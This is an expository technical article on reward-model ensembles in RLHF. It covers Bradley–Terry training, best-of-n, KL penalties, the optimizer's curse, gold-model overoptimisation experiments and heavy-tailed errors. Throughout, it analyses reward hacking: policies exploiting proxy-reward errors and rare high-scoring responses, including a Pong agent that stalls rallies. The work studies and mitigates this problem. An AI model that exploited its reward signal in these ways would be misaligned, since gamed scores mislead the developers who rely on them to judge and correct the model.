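# Ensembles of Reward Models for Reducing Overestimation in Policy Optimisation

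## How a policy is trained against a learned reward

An ensemble of reward models consists of separately trained models, called members, that all score the same output, and an aggregation rule, such as the mean or the minimum, that combines their scores into one number. The spread of the members' scores for one output is their disagreement. Developers use ensembles in reinforcement learning to guard against overestimation. A system trained to maximise a learned score tends to find outputs that the score rates too highly, so its estimated performance exceeds its real performance.

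Policies are most often trained against a learned reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy, which is the model being trained, reads a prompt and writes a response. The reward model reads both and returns a number meant to reflect how much a person would like the response. Reward models are used because human judgment is slow and expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, using a learned reward for the rest.

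A reward model is a surrogate model, a learned substitute for something that is hard to measure. Other surrogate models estimate the long-run value of an action, the dynamics of an environment or the quality of a design. Optimising against any of them leads to the same overestimation problem, and researchers used ensembles of value and environment models before anyone applied the idea to language models.

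### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to grade either of them consistently, so the training data for a reward model usually consist of comparisons: a prompt x, two responses, and a label for the one that the rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links these labels to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

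P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

To train a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response scores higher. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, still starts from this loss. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random,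 because people make some mistakes however obvious the better choice is. Later descriptions often omit this correction.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the constant. If a response to one prompt scores 4 and a response to another scores 2, we cannot tell from the scores which response is better. This does no harm with a single reward model, because two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy under the standard training objective, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed.

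Arbitrary offsets in reward models' scores can do a good deal of harm when several models are combined. Suppose two members of an ensemble agree that response A beats response B by one point, but one scores the pair 1 and 0 while the other scores it 11 and 10. The minimum score always comes from the first member, so the second has no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed the arbitrary offsets by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores, which encourages every member to centre its scores on zero.

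The 2017 system built by Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble as its reward, one of several modifications that early experiments had favoured. By default, they trained three predictors, each on a fresh sample of the comparisons drawn with replacement, then normalised each one separately and averaged the results. They also used disagreement between the predictors to choose which pairs of video clips to show the raters, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Even with the ensemble, they needed to keep collecting comparisons throughout training to counter reward hacking, meaning high scores earned by exploiting errors in the reward. When they collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

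### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simplest method is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It changes no weights, but the procedure acts as a new policy that favours responses with high scores. Researchers measure how far this new policy is from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's responses y to prompts x, where π is the new policy and π₀ the original. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural, and a divergence of zero means the two policies are the same.

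For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the base policy is usually given as log n − (n − 1)/n. If no two responses tie in reward and each is individually improbable, the winner's rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is this expression. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses. At most, best-of-n always returns the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is normally the case for long free-form text.

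The compute needed for best-of-n grows quickly, since each further nat of KL divergence takes nearly three times as many samples. Sixteen samples give at most 1.8 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, and needed about 700 hours of A100 GPU time to generate and score them for 1,000 prompts.

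Reinforcement learning pays its cost once, in training, by changing the policy's weights. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

in which the KL penalty β sets a price on moving away from the starting policy. The best possible solution has a simple form: it multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant C(x) cancels in the rescaling. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another has its relative odds multiplied by e^10, roughly 22,000, and the factor is the same whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake by the reward model. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the penalty does nothing to correct such mistakes. It also discourages moves that would be real improvements.

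Nobody can compute the rescaling over all possible texts, so training uses sampled responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy in small steps and subtracts β·log(π/π₀) from the reward of each response. It usually also trains a second network to predict the expected reward, as a baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average, which cancels any offset shared by all responses to that prompt. It puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO does. Some recent work omits the KL penalty, including all five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks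 Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

Current training also relies heavily on rewards that need no learned model. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run generated code against tests. Learned rewards cover tasks that such checks cannot, and developers commonly use both in one run. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of NVIDIA's language models, the training system sends each sample to either an automatic verifier or a reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, it uses a generative reward model, which is a language model that judges each response against a fixed reference. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with both conventional and generative reward models, on the grounds that the generative ones are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

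Generative judges have become more popular as language models have grown better at reasoning, according to Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Another approach splits quality into a rubric of explicit criteria and has a language model assess each one. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that it depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

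### The gold-model experiment

Measuring how far a learned reward departs from human judgment would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of the humans. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. On 90% of those labels they trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores served as the proxy reward. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by PPO, and used the gold model to measure how much the policies had actually improved. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, they shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy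 averaged zero, which made the gap between proxy and gold scores meaningful.

The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, then levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, the gold reward fitted two curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a controls the initial gain and b the eventual loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n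 formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results at 60,000.

On this curve, overestimation is the vertical gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward of the chosen policy. The gap arises because optimisation favours responses whose proxy scores are too high. Overoptimisation is the part of the horizontal axis beyond the peak, where more optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. The table uses invented constants for best-of-n, a = 0.8 and b = 0.16, and sets the proxy reward equal to d, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d.

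| d | KL (nats) | Samples n | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 2.04 |

The proxy reward overestimates the gold reward from the first row, but overoptimisation begins only after d = 2.5. At d = 2 the proxy reward is already about double the gold reward, yet drawing more samples would still improve the responses. The policies at d = 2 and d = 3 have the same gold reward, although the proxy reward is one point higher at d = 3.

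Larger proxies did better, mainly through a smaller b. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Policy size had little effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also acknowledge that a gold model cannot reveal errors in the human labels, and that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people.

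The design has nevertheless become the standard test for remedies, including ensembles. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it with openly available models before testing ensembles on it, and added a variant with 25% of the labels flipped because human raters disagree roughly that often. The reinforcement-learning curve also appears in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves and so have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the results of these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

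Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplied one, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Moving the policy further than the data support risks overoptimisation, and ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

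## Why optimisation overestimates the reward

In the gold-model experiment, the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward from the beginning, but the gold reward fell only later. Selection on noise is enough to explain the early gap, because the response with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high, even if the reward model has no bias. Distribution shift widens the gap as training goes on. The policy moves towards responses unlike those in the comparison data. On these responses the reward model is extrapolating, and its errors can become large and systematic.

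### Selection on noise

Suppose each response's score equals its true quality plus an error that averages zero. The score of a randomly picked response will be right on average, but the score of the highest-scoring one will be too high on average, because a positive error makes a response more likely to be picked.

To show this formally, let qᵢ be the fixed true quality of response i, sᵢ its score, and w the response with the highest score. Then

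E[max sᵢ] ≥ max E[sᵢ] = max qᵢ ≥ E[q_w].

The first inequality holds because the highest score is never below any response's score, so its average is at least as high as any one response's average. The equality holds because the scores are unbiased, and the last step holds because no winner can be better than the best response. The expected winning score is therefore at least the winner's expected quality, and it is strictly higher unless the best response always wins. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a similar proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

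Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Bidders at auctions face a related problem, the winner's curse. If an oil field is worth about the same to every company, the company that most overestimates its value will tend to win the auction and pay too much.

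The size of the effect depends on the number of options and how much they differ. With three options of equal value and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. Real differences in value reduce the overestimation because errors then change the winner less often, but the reduction is fairly slow. If the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is still 0.54 too high. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader found a mistake in the simulation.

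Errors that are correlated across options also do less harm. An error that raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount does not change which option is selected. When a reward model scores responses to the same prompt, only errors that differ between those responses can affect the selection.

### An example with 100 responses

Responses to a prompt differ in quality, so we model true quality and the reward model's error as independent standard normal variables. We sample 100 responses from a policy and keep the one with the highest score.

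Each score is the sum of two independent variables with variance one, so it has variance two and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The expected winning score is therefore 1.414 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The winner's expected quality is about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is overestimation. More generally, as Gao and colleagues show for normal variables, the share of the score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. If the error had a standard deviation of two instead of one, the winner's expected score would rise to 5.61, but its expected quality would drop to 1.12.

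The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of responses. The last column gives the average quality of the best of the n responses, which is the average we would get by selecting with perfect scores.

| Responses n | Winning score | True quality of winner | Overestimation | Best quality available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
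| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Overestimation and true quality both increase with each row. Selecting on a noisy score wastes some of the search by favouring candidates whose scores are too high, but in this example more search always improves true quality.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that treats each estimate as noisy and moves it towards a prior expectation. In this example, the correction halves every score, which removes the overestimation completely but doesn't improve the choice, because the same response still scores highest. The correction can change which response scores highest only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6 and becomes the better choice. A single reward model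 gives a score but no error variance. Disagreement within an ensemble is one way to estimate that variance.

### How noise grows with the search

The example relies on normal distributions, but a more general limit exists. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that if a reward model picks the best of K candidates, the expected overestimation is at most

√(2 v log K),

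plus any constant error that applies to the whole prompt. For normal errors, v is the error variance. For other errors, v is a number for which E[exp(t·e)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) at every t, a condition known as sub-Gaussian. It requires that large errors be at least as rare as they are under a normal distribution of variance v.

The proof is short. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K candidates, and for any t > 0,

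E[max eₖ] ≤ (1/t) · log E[Σ exp(t·eₖ)] ≤ (log K)/t + t·v/2.

The first step uses Jensen's inequality and the fact that one term of a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum. The second applies the sub-Gaussian condition to each of the K terms. Setting t = √(2 log K / v) minimises the right-hand side and gives the bound. The candidates' errors need not be independent.

For K = 100 and v = 1 the bound is 3.03, compared with an actual overestimation of 1.77 in the example. It is loose because it limits the largest of the 100 errors, and the winning response usually has a smaller one. In simulations by Afrin and Shihab with up to 32 candidates, overestimation never exceeded 56% of the bound. A second bound, twice as large, limits how much true quality we lose by choosing with the proxy instead of perfect scores. It is even looser, at 6.07 compared with an actual loss of 0.73.

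Because of the logarithm, overestimation from noise grows slowly with the number of candidates. Squaring that number raises the bound by about 41%. The KL divergence of best-of-n also grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so overestimation from noise rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves this way, attributing the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and a, the initial slope of the gold reward, to selection on noise.

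Reducing v helps at every K, and one way to reduce it is to average several reward models, as the next section shows. The same bias is worse in value-based methods such as Q-learning, because each inflated maximum becomes a training target for later estimates.

The bound requires each new candidate's error to satisfy the same limit, whatever the search has already tried. Best-of-n meets this condition if the errors on the base policy's responses are sub-Gaussian, since it always samples from that policy. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only where the condition still holds. They warn that the condition can fail when the policy is being trained against the scores.

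### Distribution shift

Reinforcement learning usually takes the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n does. Each update builds on the previous one, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The policy can soon produce text that the comparison data barely cover.

The data place few limits on the scores of such text. Even on familiar text, comparisons show which response is better but not directly by how much. If raters always prefer the better of two responses, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the difference between proxy and gold reward can therefore grow without limit, even when training has minimised the loss perfectly.

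The best policy under a KL penalty shows what these errors do. As the previous section explained, it is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call λ. Write the proxy reward as the gold reward r* plus an error ε. The exponential then splits into two factors:

exp((r* + ε)/β) = exp(r*/β) · exp(ε/β).

Training on the proxy therefore gives the same policy as training on the gold reward, except that each response's probability is multiplied by exp(ε/β) and then rescaled. Errors have a larger effect when the penalty is weaker. An error of one point multiplies the probability by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 7.4 when β = 0.5.

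Whether this lowers the gold reward depends on which responses the errors favour. *GARDO* (2025), a study of reward hacking in image generators, notes that the proxy causes no reward hacking between two outputs as long as it ranks them correctly. Proposition 3 of Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives the total loss for all responses to a prompt. In an equivalent form, the gold reward lost by training on the proxy is

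−Cov(r*, W), with W = exp(ε/β) / E[exp(ε/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over responses from the policy trained on the gold reward. If ε is the same for every response, W equals one and nothing is lost. If ε is independent of the gold reward, the covariance is zero and again nothing is lost, although the proxy may still overestimate the policy badly. The loss is large when high errors go to responses with low gold reward. The weights grow exponentially as β shrinks, but the loss itself can never exceed the range of the gold reward.

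### Why true quality falls

Overoptimisation cannot occur in the normal example, because with independent normal errors the expected quality of a response rises in proportion to its score, however high the score. Nor can it occur in training with a KL penalty if quality and error are both standard normal. The best policy then has an average quality and an average overestimation of 1/β each, so halving β doubles both. Gao and colleagues' gold rewards did fall, so they concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or something other than selection on noise caused the fall.

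One possibility is a systematic error on responses that are rare at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy writes three kinds of response:

- ordinary ones, 89.9% of the time, with a gold and proxy reward of 0
- good ones, 10% of the time, with a gold and proxy reward of 1
- bad ones, 0.1% of the time, with a gold reward of −2 but a proxy reward of 2

The reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of the responses. The table gives the best policy for each strength of the KL penalty.

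| β | KL (nats) | Share of bad responses | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 32% | 1.22 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 99.5% | 2.00 | −1.99 |

At first the policy mostly shifts from ordinary to good responses, and both rewards rise. But the bad responses gain probability faster and eventually make up most of the policy's output. A test of the reward model on 100 random responses before training would probably have included no bad ones.

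A wrong score can also do harm without being the highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad response whose proxy reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best response. The gold reward then rises more slowly.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) worked out when true reward must eventually decline under best-of-n sampling. They replace each proxy score with its percentile among the base policy's responses, scaled from 0 to 1, and treat true reward as a function of that percentile. As n grows, the selected response's percentile concentrates near 1, so with enough samples only the very top of the range matters. If true reward falls as the proxy score rises there, adding samples must eventually reduce the true reward.

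The decline depends on this condition, although Khalaf and colleagues call it inevitable. If true reward changes direction at most once over the range, its slopes at the two ends determine which of four patterns it follows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or steady decline. The normal example gives steady improvement because higher scores always mean better responses on average.

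A proxy reward can mislead optimisation even when it is wrong about only a small share of responses. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy match the true reward except among the highest proxy scores, where they reversed the relationship between the two. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n at around 50 samples. Best-of-n selects a response from that top 5% about 40% of the time with 10 samples and 92% of the time with 50.

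They also used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on labels from a larger gold model. In some of these runs, the gold reward rose and then fell. In others, the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and the original policy remained the best. Stopping at the peak avoids the decline, but their method for finding the peak needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses.

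### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality can also fall back when the errors are independent of quality, if very large errors are common enough. This can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Stock returns are a familiar example of heavy tails, whereas normal distributions have light tails.

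In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study selecting responses whose score exceeds a threshold and then raising that threshold indefinitely. If the errors in the score are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality, the average quality of the selected responses returns to the base policy's average. A very high score then most likely comes from an enormous error and ordinary quality, because a moderately large error combined with unusually high quality is much rarer. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

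"Catastrophic Goodhart" is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is called catastrophic because the proxy reward becomes enormous while quality is no better than before optimisation.

A KL penalty does not prevent this, because a policy can gain a very high reward by producing huge errors very rarely. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, so that the base policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. Raising this to 1% of responses adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million in one response out of 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation one, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues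 prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an average reward as high as we like with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. They do not prove that training will find such a policy, and they note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

Their measurements of two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, suggest that this was not the main problem in those models. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, while its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also ran a gradient-based search for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the average and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of roughly 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible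 text, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

If reward models have light tails, independent errors cannot explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, meaning that features that push the proxy score too high may also make a response worse. The alternative is that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavy-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues leave the question open.

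Optimisation can fail even if the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward model scores middling responses noisily and all others perfectly. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed, yet the highest scores all go to middling responses, because only they can have large positive errors. Stricter selection therefore eventually stops improving quality.

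### What a KL penalty fixes

A KL penalty limits distribution shift by keeping the policy closer to the responses the reward model was trained on. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is the most common way to keep the reward model accurate during training. If the reward model's errors have light tails, limiting the KL divergence also limits the reward the policy can gain from them.

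The KL penalty neither corrects the reward model's mistakes nor rules out rare exploits. A policy that always gives a response with starting probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the starting policy, so moving entirely to the one-in-a-thousand bad responses in the table produces a divergence of at most 6.9 nats. Best-of-n experiments regularly reach larger divergences. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty even widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given KL divergence, because it raised only the proxy reward.

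Heavy-tailed errors call for a different penalty or reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compared the KL penalty with penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, which more heavily penalise large increases in the probability of rare responses. With heavy-tailed proxy rewards, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but followed the proxy more steadily under the Rényi penalties. Clipping the reward to a fixed range also removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the goal when true rewards are themselves heavy-tailed. For instance, clipping would remove a trading system's incentive to avoid the largest losses.

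## How much overestimation averaging can remove

Averaging several reward models lowers the error variance v, which reduces the overestimation that comes from selecting on noise. The size of the reduction depends on the number of models and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### The error of an average

Suppose an ensemble has J members that score on a common scale, and each member's score is the true quality plus an error. Every error averages zero and has variance s², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The error of the mean score is the mean of the errors. To get its variance, we add up all the variances and covariances and divide by J²:

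Var(mean error) = (1/J²) · [J·s² + J(J − 1)·ρ·s²] = s² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The bracket contains J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρs². The formula comes from survey statistics, where it shows how much less a sample tells us when its members resemble one another. It can also be written as

ρ·s² + (1 − ρ)·s²/J.

Adding members shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If the errors are independent, the variance is s²/J. If they are identical, averaging has no effect.

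The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members that would give the same error variance:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.1 therefore limits any ensemble to the equivalent of ten independent members, and a correlation of 0.5 limits it to two.

The formula uses the correlation between members' errors, not their scores. If quality and error both have variance one and the errors are independent, two members' scores have a correlation of 0.5 because both depend on quality. Using 0.5 in the formula would give five members an effective size of 1.67 instead of the correct 5.

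When members differ in accuracy, Afrin and Shihab define the effective size as the average member's error variance divided by the error variance of the mean. A high value doesn't guarantee that the ensemble is more accurate than its best member. Two independent members with error variances of 1 and 9 have an effective size of 2, but their mean has an error variance of 2.5, so the better member alone is more accurate.

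### The best of 100 responses, chosen by an ensemble

In the earlier example, a single reward model chose the best of 100 responses, with quality and error both of variance one. The winner had a true quality of 1.77 and an overestimation of 1.77. If five independent reward models choose by their mean score instead, the error variance falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation of the scores falls to 1.095. The winning score averages 1.095 × 2.51, or 2.75. Quality accounts for 1/1.2 of that, or 2.29, leaving an overestimation of 0.46.

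| Members | Correlation | Effective size | Winning score | True quality of winner | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.17 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 3.10 | 2.03 | 1.07 |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

Averaging five independent members removes about 74% of the overestimation. Correlation between members limits this reduction. At a correlation of 0.5, five members remove 33% and no number can remove more than 42%, so most of the possible gain comes from the first few members. Reducing the correlation of the five members from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut overestimation to 0.85, which is lower than an ensemble of unlimited size can reach at 0.5.

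The gain in true quality is smaller, since even perfect scores would only raise it to 2.51. It is still worth having, because a single reward model would need about 1,000 responses to match the quality that five independent members get from 100.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy in the normal example has an average quality of 1/β regardless of v, and its overestimation is v/β. Five independent members therefore cut overestimation by 80% at a given β without changing quality. The policy also has to move less far, because the KL divergence is (1 + v)/(2β²). At β = 0.5, a policy trained on one reward model reaches a quality of 2 at a KL divergence of 4 nats, while a policy trained on the ensemble reaches it at 2.4 nats.

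The effective size also determines accuracy when models choose between a right and a wrong answer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) assumes that the log-odds each model assigns to the right answer are normally distributed across questions, with equal correlation between models. If the log-odds have a mean and standard deviation of one, a single model is right 84% of the time and the average of five uncorrelated models is right 99% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of five models is right 90% of the time, and adding more models can raise this to at most 92%.

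### What the trained policy converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider an ensemble of n reward models drawn independently from one distribution, for example by repeating the training with new random seeds. They define r̄ as the average reward over all the models that this procedure could produce. Their Theorem 3 shows that as n grows, the gold reward of the policy trained on the ensemble's mean converges to that of the policy trained on r̄. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

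If r̄ equals the gold reward r*, the ensemble-trained policy does as well in the limit as one trained on r*. If r̄ has a bias that differs between responses to the same prompt, the policy converges to one that exploits the errors in r̄.

The proof has two steps. Write G(r) for the gold reward of the optimal policy under reward r. The first step shows that similar rewards lead to policies with similar gold reward:

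|G(r) − G(s)| ≤ C · sd(r*) · ‖r − s‖.

Here sd(r*) is the standard deviation of the gold reward over the starting policy's responses, and ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards on those responses. The second step uses the variance formula with ρ = 0, because independent draws vary around r̄ without correlation. If one member's typical distance from r̄ is σ, the typical distance for the mean of n members is σ/√n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the proof for the unbiased case, and replacing r* with r̄ in the second step gives the proof for the biased case.

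The theorem assumes independent draws, bounded rewards and training that finds the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective.

The constant C depends on the bound on the rewards and can be very large. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, C is at most e^(2/β)/β, which is 7.4 at β = 1, 109 at β = 0.5 and almost five billion at β = 0.1. Two policies' gold rewards can differ by at most 2 here, so with a weak penalty the theorem guarantees nothing useful for an ensemble of realistic size. It establishes where the policy ends up with unlimited members, but a developer can't use it to decide how many to train.

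Practical training also falls short of the optimum. On a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated that the largest possible gain in reward was 2.76 over the range of KL divergence they studied. Best-of-n reached 2.72, but the best GRPO and PPO runs reached only 2.12 and 2.08. They did not test ensembles.

Independent draws are easy to arrange, but they don't make the members' errors independent. A member's error is the sum of two parts:

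rᵢ − r* = (r̄ − r*) + (rᵢ − r̄).

The first part is the same for every member that the training procedure could produce. Its variance across responses is the floor ρs² in the variance formula. The second part comes from the individual training run, and averaging removes it. Repeating the training with new seeds therefore does not remove mistakes that the data or the pretrained model causes in every run.

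Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, measured both parts of the error for numerical estimates instead of rewards. They asked 15 language models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and collected about 350 answers per question from each model. After they subtracted a model's average error on each question, its remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated, as we would expect from independent sampling. But in a typical model, the average error on each question accounted for 91% of the error variance, so thirty answers from one model were worth only 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models would be worth 1.65, given the correlation of 0.59 between models.

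Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

### Measured correlations

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of ensembles of actual reward models. Their largest ensemble in this experiment had four members: two built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, and two on the language models Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. The members scored responses from two small language models. The true quality of the responses was unknown, so they estimated each member's errors by subtracting the scores of a separate Llama-based reward model from the member's scores.

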